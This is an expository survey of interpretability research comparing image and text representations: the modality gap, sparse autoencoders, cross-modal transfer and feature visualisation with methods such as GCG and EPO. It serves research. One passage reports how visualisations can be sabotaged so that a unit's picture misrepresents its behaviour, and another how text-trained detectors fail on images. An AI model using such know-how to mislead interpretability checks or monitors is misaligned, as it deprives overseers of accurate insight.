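In a shared representation space, the vectors for images and the vectors for text tend to occupy separate regions, which researchers call the modality gap. It may look like proof that the model has two sets of concepts, but a small invented example shows why it isn't:

| Input | Dog | Cat | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| photograph of a dog | 1 | 0 | 5 |
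| photograph of a cat | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| "cat" | 0 | 1 | −5 |

The two photographs are 1.4 apart, while the photograph of the dog is 10 away from the word "dog". Yet the first coordinate represents dogs exactly the same way for images and text.

The gap can still make a detector fail. Suppose a researcher fits one on words alone, and it computes dog − cat + 0.2 × modality + 1, with a positive result meaning "dog". It correctly gives 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". But it gives 3 for the photograph of the dog and 1 for the photograph of the cat, so it calls both dogs. The modality coordinate was the same for every word, so the researcher could not have found the problem from the words. In this example, subtracting each modality's average vector beforehand would fix it.

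Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that, in real models, the difference between the averages explains most but not all of the gap, and that shifting the averages so that they coincide worsens matching between pictures and captions.

### Dictionaries that split by modality

Many of the features that ordinary sparse autoencoders learn from contrastive models respond only to images or only to text, which seems to support the view that there are two sets of concepts.

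Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, measured this split in CLIP with a Modality Dominance Score. They gave the model $m$ pictures with captions and compared how strongly feature $k$ responded to each picture, $(Z_I)_{ik}$, and to its caption, $(Z_T)_{ik}$:

$$R(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{(Z_I)_{ik}}{(Z_I)_{ik} + (Z_T)_{ik}}.$$

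A feature that responds only to pictures scores 1, one that responds only to captions scores 0, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.5. They classed a feature as image-dominant if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, text-dominant if it was more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal otherwise.

One image-dominant feature responded to repeating patterns and another to things that were partly ocean blue. Text-dominant features included one for affectionate couples and one for signs of strong emotion, such as the word "terrifying" and exclamation marks. Cross-modal features included one for people exercising and one for outdoor scenery. These examples fit the earlier conclusion that images and text share concepts that are both visible and easy to put into words.

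Yan and colleagues say that most features are cross-modal, but they count a feature as cross-modal if its score is within one standard deviation of the average. That makes the result almost inevitable, because most values in a typical distribution fall in that range. The classes also depend on where the average is. CLIP's scores lean toward text, so suppose the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.08. A feature that responds equally to pictures and captions, with a score of 0.50, would then count as image-dominant, while one that responds twice as strongly to captions, with a score of about 0.33, would count as cross-modal.

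They also removed features and checked how well the remaining ones identified the gender of people in pictures and captions. Removing image-dominant features from pictures lowered the probability of the original label from 0.834 to 0.785, compared with 0.815 when random features were removed. Removing text-dominant features from captions lowered it from 0.709 to 0.639, compared with 0.699 for random ones. The effects are in the expected direction, though small for pictures.

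Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that the split between image and text features partly comes from the method used to find them. Many dictionaries can rebuild the same vectors almost equally well, and nothing in an ordinary sparse autoencoder's training favors one with shared features. They assumed that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in images and text. They then added a small term to the training objective that rewards using similar features for a picture and its caption.

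Such a term might create shared features where none exist, so they first tested it on artificial data with known features. When the two modalities used different directions for the same concept, autoencoders with and without the term recovered the true features equally well, which suggests that the term did not create false shared features. When the directions were the same, the autoencoder without the term correctly matched 29% of the pattern of feature use, and the one with it matched 52%.

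They then trained both versions on a million vectors from each of six contrastive models. The table shows how much of the match between pictures and captions comes from features active in both modalities, relative to features active in only one. It also shows the drop in retrieval accuracy (finding the right caption for a picture, or the reverse) after removing the single-modality features.

| Model | Shared relative to single-modality, ordinary | Same, with added term | Accuracy lost, ordinary | Same, with added term |
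|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

For the smaller CLIP model, single-modality features account for about three times as much of the match as shared features do when the ordinary dictionary is used, while shared features account for four times as much as single-modality ones with the other dictionary. Both dictionaries rebuild the vectors about equally well. A researcher who had trained only the ordinary dictionary could have concluded that CLIP represents images and text separately.

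With the added term, removing the single-modality features nearly closed the modality gap and hardly affected retrieval in five of the six models. Many of these features concerned the form of the input, such as bad cropping in pictures or patterns of names in captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that shared features account for the entire match. Removing the single-modality features still lowered accuracy by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model. In SigLIP2, these features account for about 40% of the match on the first measure, even though retrieval doesn't need them. The experiments also cover only contrastive models, whose training pairs pictures with captions directly.

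### Using directions found in text on images

Earlier studies of adapter-based models concluded that the activations for a picture and a word for the same thing point in similar directions in the middle or later layers. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) took sparse autoencoders trained on text and measured how well they reconstructed image activations. Neo and colleagues (2025) decoded image patches into words with the model's final output vectors, a method that naturally works better near the output.

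Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found a match at a much earlier layer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. To get a concept's direction at a given layer, they took the model's activations on a word such as "apple" and subtracted the average activations over 100 other words. They also subtracted the activations for a plain grey picture from each image's activations, which removes much of the offset between modalities.

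In their simplest test, they compared the directions for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In Gemma's early and late layers, each word's direction was reliably more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both directions were more similar to random noise than to any of the photographs. InternVL 3 8B, another model they tested, didn't show this breakdown. A detector built from text could therefore work on images at layer 10 of Gemma and fail at layer 18. The test also compares groups of photographs, so it doesn't measure the error rate on single pictures, which a monitor would need.

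For a wider range of concepts, they adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its activations pointed in the same direction as the word's. They then asked a different model, GPT-5, to identify the result. Given a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities from layer 1, more than 70% of the seasons and over 30% of the celebrations. The result for seasons is weaker than it looks, because guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. It failed to recognise famous people, nationalities and typical tasks for a language model at nearly every layer.

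Recognition collapsed in Gemma's middle layers here too, and in the late layers it recovered to only about 15 to 25% for animals, celebrations and cities. A failure doesn't show that the concepts don't match, because the search may have missed a suitable image. Some successes are also ambiguous, because many of the images contained written words instead of a picture of the thing.

Wybitul and colleagues find the early match surprising because nobody trained Gemma to match images and text at any particular layer. But Gemma's image encoder is a version of SigLIP, which Google had already trained to match images with captions. Part of the match at layer 1 may come from that training and from the adapter.

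Text can also supply a direction for editing an image's vector. Dhimoïla and colleagues added the vector for "is not red but blue" to the vector for a picture of a ruby, aiming to retrieve a sapphire. The result was unlike the vector of any real picture, because the text vector also carried features that only text uses. Keeping only the features shared by images and text made the edited vectors more realistic. Their average score, which is lower for vectors more like those of real images, fell from between 0.86 and 0.99 to between 0.61 and 0.77, depending on the model. Retrieval on a collection of fashion photographs already worked about as well without this filtering, so its main effect was to make the vectors more realistic.

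These results, along with Murphy and Brostow's success in steering Qwen3-VL, suggest that directions from text often work on images for common visible things. How well they work depends on the layer and on how researchers handle the offset between modalities. There is much less evidence for people, nationalities and abstract tasks.

### When a concept is missing from the training pairs

All the models above learned from many pictures paired with text. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, asked what happens to a concept that an image encoder and a language model both have, but that never appears in the paired training. Their follow-up, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), describes the experiment:

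1. Take an image encoder trained to classify photographs into ImageNet's categories, so that it can recognise a pizza, and a language model that knows the word "pizza".
2. Remove every example involving pizza and a few other chosen concepts from a set of pictures with text.
3. Train an adapter between the two models on the remaining examples.
4. Show the combined model about 100 photographs of each missing concept and check whether it gives the right word.

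| Combined model | Concepts removed from pairs | Full set of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches pictures to prompts, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Writes captions, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

LLaVA normally uses CLIP's image encoder, which has already learned from captions. Gideoni and colleagues replaced it with an image classifier that had not, which makes this a fair test of whether separately learned concepts connect on their own. The concepts mostly did not connect.

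The failures weren't always complete. The 7-billion-parameter model described a pizza as a "round pie with a crust", which is nearly right but counts as a failure because the word "pizza" is missing. It called an umbrella a kite, but it named a toothbrush correctly. In LLaVA, the training also adjusted the language model, which may have made it less likely to write words that the remaining examples never used. That can't explain the smaller models' failures, since their language model stayed frozen.

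This result can be reconciled with Murphy and Brostow's success in carrying new categories between language models and image classifiers, because that transfer was partial and often conveyed only the general kind of thing. An adapter that sends a pizza to roughly the right region would produce a description of a pie, but naming a pizza requires more precision. Both results fit models that arrange categories somewhat alike, but not closely enough to name a category without an example.

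### The argument that no linear map will work

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the failure follows from the data and that larger models won't repair it. Write $v_i$ for the first model's vector for concept $i$ and $w_i$ for the second's. They prove that a linear map that sends every $v_i$ to $w_i$ exists if and only if

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

for every set of numbers $a_i$. In other words, every sum that holds among the first model's concepts must also hold among the second's. If an image model represents a zebra as horse plus stripes, a linear map must send the zebra to the language model's "horse" plus "stripes". If the language model's vector for "zebra" is elsewhere, the map will miss it.

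They tested this with 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". For text models, they computed "queen" − "king" + "man" and checked whether "woman" was among the ten nearest of 746 concepts. For image models, they did the same with averages over 5 to 10 pictures of each concept. The text models solved more than 75% of the analogies and the image models fewer than 45%. Many of the analogies involve concepts such as countries and capitals, which a few photographs represent poorly.

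If an analogy's sum holds in text but not in images, the theorem rules out an exact linear map from text to images. It doesn't rule out one from images to text, which is the direction an adapter uses. Ruling that out would take a sum that holds in images but not in text.

The theorem is also about exact equality, whereas the analogies hold only roughly. An image model with 768-dimensional vectors has more dimensions than the test has concepts, so, for the reason given earlier, an exact map will nearly always exist. This doesn't show whether a fitted map works on new concepts, and the missing-concept experiment is better evidence about that than the theorem.

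Gideoni and colleagues also compared the models' similarity scores for pairs of scenes. The typical difference between an image model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models from the same family. A text model from that family differed even more from CLIP's text encoder, by 11.2 times the same baseline, so this measure doesn't isolate the effect of modality.

Their argument against more complex maps is that a map can't restore lost information. For example, no map can recover the shade of a green picture from the caption "green". That is a good reason why the two representations can't be equivalent. But an adapter has to map the picture to the word, and it can easily discard the shade.

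### What carries over once a picture has a word

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, report a success with a similar setup. They froze an image encoder and a language model and trained only the mapping between them. The training examples taught the names of specific things, such as parrots and koalas, and the researchers progressively removed examples of broader categories, such as "bird" and "animal". Even after they removed every such example, the combined model could still apply the broader categories to pictures.

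The experiments differ in what they withheld from training. Xu and colleagues gave the model examples linking pictures of parrots to the word, and the language model had already learned from text that a parrot is a bird. Gideoni and colleagues withheld the link between picture and word. Together, the experiments suggest that a model needs examples to connect pictures to a word, but that once it has made the connection, it can apply at least some knowledge learned from text to the pictures. We would expect this if the adapter placed the picture of a parrot near the language model's existing concept of a parrot, though it doesn't prove that the picture and the word share one feature. Xu and colleagues tested only modest-sized models and only this kind of category. They also tried to test spatial relations such as "above" and "below", but the models failed to learn the basic task.

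Other knowledge doesn't transfer so easily between images and text. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found that leading models that generate images and text could reproduce famous film artwork almost perfectly from memory, yet got crucial details wrong when describing it in writing. They found the same split in controlled experiments with artificial data. A model may therefore have a shared concept of a film while storing the details of its poster in a form that only image generation can use.

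The form of the input can also change how a model extends a new category. If every example is a red ball, the category could be red things or balls. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, found that models resolve this kind of ambiguity differently depending on whether the examples are pictures or text. A model could do this even with shared features for "red" and "ball", by weighting them differently in each modality.

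### Whether the strong convergence claim survives

Gideoni and colleagues write in the abstract of their first paper that their results "falsify a strong version" of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently powerful models of different modalities converge on equivalent representations. In the follow-up, they add that weaker versions, in which the representations partly agree, probably hold. The strong version does seem untenable for ordinary pictures and captions, mainly because they contain different information. But Huh and colleagues had proved convergence only for one-to-one observations and expected it to be limited elsewhere, so the results refute a stronger claim than the one they proved.

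The prediction that larger models won't help is less secure. The largest combined model in the experiment, with 7 billion parameters, did much better on missing concepts than the small ones, although it also differed from them in other ways. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports that newer, more capable language models keep becoming more similar to vision models if the captions are clean and informative. This differs from what Koepke and colleagues found with newer models.

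Some evidence suggests that better agreement between a model's image encoder and its language model has practical benefits. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Versions whose encoder shared more nearest neighbours with the language model did better on four tests that vision-language models often fail, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two tests that depend more on reasoning, the correlation was close to zero. Gideoni and colleagues have not yet shown that improving the agreement in a given model reduces its failures.

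The missing-concept experiment provides less evidence about the natural abstraction hypothesis than its headline suggests. Gideoni and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that both models already had, and the image classifier had them because people had labelled its training photographs. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the two models would form the same concepts independently. Like the newly sighted children, the two networks lacked the match between concepts they already had.

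## Constructing the input that most activates a unit, in images and in text

After finding a feature in a model, researchers still have to work out what it represents. They can search a dataset for the inputs that activate it most, or construct such an input from scratch, which is called feature visualisation. In principle, feature visualisation gives a direct way to compare an image model with a text model. If both have a "dog" feature, the input constructed for the image model should look like a dog, and the one for the text model should read like text about dogs. The technique works on images, with some reservations, but the standard procedure fails on text.

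### From noise to a picture

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure for an image classifier:

1. Choose a unit and start from an image $x$ made of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and calculate the gradient of the unit's activation $a(x)$ with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives the effect on the activation of making each pixel slightly brighter or darker.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
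4. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

Without further restraint, this produces an image dominated by fine noise, which activates the unit strongly but means little to a person, much like the adversarial images described earlier. Part of the cause seems to be that many networks skip pixels between layers, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. Researchers restrain the image in three main ways:

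- They penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. This removes noise but also weakens genuine edges.
- They shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- They use a generative model to keep the image realistic. The results look most like photographs, but it can be hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generative model.

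An image optimized under weak constraints may look unlike any photograph, while strong constraints make it look natural but can bring back misleading correlations. If most of the dogs in a dataset stand on grass, for example, the photographs that activate a unit most won't show whether it responds to the dogs or to the grass. A generative model trained on those photographs may also put grass under every dog.

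A single constructed image can also mislead. For one unit, the procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers generated several images at once and optimized them to differ from each other, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. The dataset images that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur.

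### Whether the pictures help people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether constructed images help people predict what a network will do. Participants saw reference images for one part of an image classifier, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time with constructed reference images and 92% with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part. They were also faster and more confident when the reference images were photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing parts that earlier researchers had considered especially interpretable made little difference.

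This test may favour photographs, because the reference photographs came from the same collection as the two that participants had to choose between. Constructed images are claimed to have the advantage of showing what causes a unit to activate. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested this more directly by asking people to predict how covering part of a picture, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. Accuracy was 68% with constructed images and 60% with no reference images. The constructed images had no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives.

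*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that people can solve these choice tasks without understanding the unit. Participants often see images that barely activate the unit as well as images that activate it strongly. If the weak examples show corn, participants can rule out a new photograph of corn without knowing what the strong examples have in common. This may have inflated the scores in Borowski and colleagues' study, but it doesn't explain why participants did better with photographs than with constructed images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weak examples, they still scored 73% with a photograph and 65% with a constructed image.

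*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine vision models and found that units did not become easier to interpret as models got larger. The newest models seemed even harder to interpret than older ones. If larger models' concepts came closer to human ones, their units might be expected to become easier to interpret, so this is evidence against convergence. The evidence is weak, because a concept may correspond to a direction that combines many units.

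Visualisation methods have improved since then. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated Zimmermann's test with 174 people and found that the choice of visualisation method significantly affected their accuracy. *VITAL* (2025) reports that 58 participants found its images easier to understand than those of other methods, including when describing an image in their own words. But an improvement over earlier constructed images doesn't show that the new ones are more useful than photographs.

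### Whether the pictures show how the network normally works

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They gave a classifier a small detector that distinguished photographs from the artificial images produced during visualisation. A new unit copied the classifier's "feather" unit when the input was a photograph and its "donut" unit otherwise, so it responded to feathers in photographs but its visualisation showed a donut.

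The trick works because the procedure starts from noise and never produces anything resembling a photograph, so the detector can detect at every step that the image is artificial. Geirhos and colleagues used it to scramble the visualisations of a classifier's entire final layer, while the classifier's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly identical without changing that network's accuracy.

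Few people would sabotage a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks. A good visualisation of a "cat" unit should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that constructed images mostly took different paths through the network from natural ones, and they conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. An image that takes an unusual path still shows something that can activate the unit, but it is poor evidence of what usually does. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a visualisation's reliability without already knowing a good deal about the network.

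### Where text breaks the procedure

In a language model, one can calculate the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to a token's embedding, but step 3 fails because even a small change to the embedding produces a vector that matches no token in the vocabulary.

The procedure works on images because it can take small steps, each improving on the last. Text can only be changed in large steps, and the gradient may predict their effects poorly. The number of possible inputs alone doesn't explain the difficulty with text, because images have far more possibilities. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form $50{,}000^{10}$ sequences, or about $10^{47}$, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each value, has about $10^{362{,}500}$ possibilities.

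Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A unit's activation is $\exp(-d^2/0.1)$, where $d$ is the input's distance from (0.7, 0.7). Gradient ascent in the continuous embedding space would eventually reach that point, where the activation is 1. But each token has $d^2 = 0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$, so its activation is only $e^{-5.8}$, or about 0.003.

At the first token, the gradient is about (−0.018, 0.042). Swapping to the second token changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the predicted gain is 0.018 + 0.042 = 0.06. The true gain is 0, because both tokens are equally far from the peak. A tiny move toward the second token would increase the activation, but the full swap passes the point on the line closest to the peak and continues down the other side.

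### Searching continuous space and returning to tokens

The most direct remedy is to optimise the embeddings as though they were pixels, then replace each with the nearest token's embedding. In the toy example, the activation reaches 1 during the search and falls to 0.003 after the replacement. The method works only if a token's embedding lies near the best point.

Another remedy is to optimise a mixture of tokens at each position. The search gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. In the toy example, the best mixture is half of each token, at (0.5, 0.5), with an activation of 0.45, but choosing either token alone again reduces the activation to 0.003. A common refinement, the Gumbel-Softmax method, adds randomness and gradually pushes the weights toward a single token. This narrows the gap between the mixture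 and a real choice, but it also brings back the original problem, because the search behaves more like a choice among separate tokens.

Researchers tried these ideas on language models soon after the image methods became popular. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, adapted feature visualisation to Google's 2018 language model BERT. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that in that work, replacing the optimised embeddings with the nearest tokens could leave the activation low, and the Gumbel-Softmax method didn't succeed either. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) had moderate success with Gumbel-Softmax, but on smaller models.

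Targeting individual units may have made the task harder. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applied a related method to individual units in BERT and found that they don't represent clear-cut pieces of language such as words. If a unit responds to a mixture of unrelated things, even a perfect search won't produce text with one obvious meaning.

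Optimising a probability distribution over tokens, instead of choosing discrete tokens directly, can work when the answer is short. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this method to find a label for a feature, such as "animal", that lets another language model predict where the feature will be active. But a label describes what activates the feature, and finding one is much easier than writing a passage that activates it.

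### Swapping tokens

One can also stay among real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest which swaps to try. Testing every single-token change to a ten-token prompt would require about 500,000 runs of the model. One backward pass through the network gives an estimated gain for all of them. If $g$ is the gradient at one position and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the old and new tokens' embeddings, the estimate is

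$$\text{gain} \approx g \cdot (w_j - w_i).$$

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses these estimates to make a shortlist of tokens, often several hundred, for each position. It draws a few dozen single-token changes from the shortlists at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the best one. It then repeats these steps from the new prompt.

The toy example shows why testing the candidates is necessary. Add a third token at (0.6, 0.5), where the activation is 0.61, and start again from the first token:

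| Swap to | Gain the gradient predicts | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| second token, (0, 1) | 0.06 | 0 |
| third token, (0.6, 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The gradient ranks the useless swap above the good one. If the search tests both, it will still find the better token, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 the good swap may rank too low to be tested.

Real language models have a similar problem. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) checked how well the estimates predicted improvements in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among the shortlisted tokens, those with the best estimates were hardly more likely than the rest to improve the prompt, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Many useful tokens had poor estimates. The gradient therefore helps, but much less than it does with pixels.

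A search that swaps one token at a time can also get stuck. Suppose a feature responds to a name made of two tokens, and neither token has any effect alone. No single swap raises the activation, so the search gets no signal favoring the first of the two changes it needs. Cardoso and colleagues found that even runs from the same starting prompt often ended with quite different activations, depending on which swaps the search happened to try.

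### Penalising unnatural text

Prompts that maximise activation alone are usually gibberish, the textual counterpart of a noisy image. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,C(t).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation that prompt $t$ produces, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The cross-entropy $C(t)$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 9, and another has 6 and 4. The first scores higher when $\lambda = 0.1$ (7.1 against 5.6), but the second scores higher when $\lambda = 1$ (2 against −1).

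Nobody knows the best $\lambda$ for a feature in advance, so Thompson and colleagues search with eight values at once. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps one prompt for each value. At every step, it uses the gradient, as GCG does, to make 32 variants of each prompt that differ from it by one token, then chooses the best candidate for each $\lambda$. Occasionally, it discards all but one prompt to escape dead ends. This produces prompts ranging from fairly natural text with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation. One run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor.

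They tested the method on Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, with prompts of 12 tokens. In one test, they tried to make "dog" the most likely next word without using "dog" in the prompt. One fairly readable prompt, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", made "dog" about 2.6 times as likely as any other next token. A prompt that began with "canine" and soon became gibberish made it about 100 times as likely.

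One unit in layer 10 gave more informative results. It responded to "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example, if" activated it especially strongly, which suggests it adds up evidence from several phrases. People would rarely write such combinations, so a search of ordinary text could easily miss them. For prompts about as natural as ordinary text, the activations were 1 to 1.5 higher than any Thompson and colleagues found in 500 million tokens of text.

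Looking only at the strongest activations can also be misleading. Almost all the prompts that activated the same unit above 5 were phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. The search was unreliable too, since the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs that started from different random prompts. The prompts that most activated another unit, in layer 3, had no clear common meaning.

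When Thompson and colleagues targeted random directions in the model, EPO achieved higher activations than a search of 100 million tokens of text. But when they accepted only reasonably natural prompts, the text search did slightly better. As with photographs, it is hard to improve on ordinary examples when looking for natural inputs that activate a direction.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on 205 sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, counting only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO produced a higher activation than the strongest example from a text collection for 95% of the features. GPT-4o, which was given a description of each feature and its strongest examples but had no access to the model's internals, did so for only 17%.

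They also improved EPO by periodically keeping the tokens that activated the feature most and having another language model rewrite most of the rest. This lets the search change several tokens at once. The new version beat standard EPO on 60% of the features.

The upper limit of 9 is generous, since at that level the language model gives a typical token a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Thompson and colleagues regarded 6, or about 1 in 400, as the upper end of ordinary text for their model, though values from different models aren't strictly comparable. Some of the successful prompts may therefore still be quite strange.

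Constructed prompts can still correct a wrong idea of what a feature represents. The dataset examples that most activated one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO produced prompts that mentioned famous people from the past and activated it more strongly. Another feature had a misleading published description, and the constructed prompts indicated that the feature mostly responded to the number "1".

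Cardoso and colleagues compared methods on 486 features from Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ADAPT, first builds several prompts from words to which the model assigns high probability, then improves each prompt separately with a mixture of gradient-guided and model-generated swaps. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features and than EPO on 79%.

Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63% of the features, whereas Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92%. The main reason for the difference is that Graham and colleagues counted only fairly natural text, which excluded most of GCG's outputs, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of how natural the text was. Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG from six independent starting prompts, while EPO's prompts tend to become variations on a single one.

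They question whether natural text is worth aiming for. In a test with 60 features, three people rated how clearly each constructed prompt showed the feature's pattern. Adding a penalty for unnatural text to GCG did not significantly change the ratings. Prompts with higher activations got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.65 for GCG, and ADAPT's prompts got the highest ratings overall. The best way to make a prompt understandable may therefore be to search better, so that it contains the right words, even if the rest is gibberish.

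However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its strongest dataset examples, and one rater was an author of the study. Recognising a known pattern in a strange prompt is easier than working out an unknown one. A stronger test would have people use the constructed inputs to predict how a model responds to new inputs, as Borowski and colleagues did.

Natural text also matters when the prompt has a practical use. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) searches for natural-language prompts that steer a model away from traits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It reports significant improvements on sycophancy and on a preference for short-term rewards, which suggests that the method can work on broader patterns of behaviour as well as single words.

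### Difficulties that would remain if text were continuous

These results support the 2021 guess that the discreteness of text can be overcome, at least for features that a short prompt can activate. But some text features depend on long context. If a story introduces Rex as a dog, that introduction might cause a "dog" feature to activate when his name appears again 500 words later. A search over ten tokens would find the word "dog" but miss the model's ability to keep track of Rex. Other features, such as one that responds when a statement contradicts an earlier chapter, might never activate on a prompt that short.

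This difficulty is separate from the gaps between tokens, because even a perfect search through continuous embeddings could not fit a chapter into ten positions. Longer prompts would help, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 50 million possible single-token changes, and each run of the model takes longer than it does on a short prompt. An image classifier receives the whole picture at once, and the procedure can adjust every pixel.

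Graham and colleagues did include features whose activation spreads over a whole paragraph, and found that this spread mattered less than how many different words activated the feature. But their example of such a feature detects French, and ten French words are enough to identify the language. We can infer little from this result about features that depend on a particular earlier sentence.

Strange text is also harder to interpret than a strange picture, in which people can often spot fur or an eye immediately. Cardoso and colleagues constructed the prompt "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the" to activate two features at once, one for Marvel superhero films and one for magnets. A reader who doesn't know this might overlook "Stark" and "magnet" and reasonably guess that the prompt activates a feature for product launches. Finding out which words matter requires replacing them and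 measuring the effect, which is a form of attribution.

The search is also harder to constrain in text, for similar reasons. Moving a picture two pixels to the left hardly changes what it shows, so a pattern that no longer activates the unit after the move is probably noise. Text has no equally simple change that reliably preserves meaning. Replacing a word with a synonym comes close, but a feature may respond to the exact word that was replaced. A fluency penalty instead favors text that a language model rates as probable. As with a generative model of images, some of the result may then reflect the constraint rather than the feature.

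Using a model that also accepts images partly avoids these problems, because one can construct a picture to match a word's direction, as Wybitul and colleagues did with Gemma 3. The search is then continuous, and people can judge the result at a glance. But this method can work only where the model's directions for text and images match, and a picture is unlikely to replace the long passage of text that some features need.

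## Explaining outputs and reading activations when the input is text

Constructed inputs show what can activate a unit. Attribution methods instead try to explain why a model gave a particular output for a particular input, by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The highest score might go to the pixels of the muzzle when a classifier labels a photograph "dog", or to "barked" earlier in the sentence when a language model predicts the word "dog". In principle, such scores could show whether an image model and a text model recognise dogs by corresponding evidence, but only if the scores are trustworthy for both.

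### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to each pixel is the simplest score, but it fails when the model is already certain. Making the muzzle slightly clearer then changes nothing, so the gradient is near zero for the very evidence that mattered. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets around this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, meant to contain no information, and following a straight line to the real input $x$. The score of the $i$-th number in the input is

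$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the output to explain and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In words, it is the input's difference from the baseline times the average gradient along the path. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

For an image, the baseline is usually a black picture, and the path runs through dimmer versions of the photograph, which still look like photographs. For text, the baseline is usually the embedding of the padding token, a filler for unused positions, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. The vector halfway between "good" and the padding token does not represent any word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) adds that padding is not a neutral baseline in the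 way black is, because training never adjusts its embedding, which may happen to lie close to that of a meaningful word.

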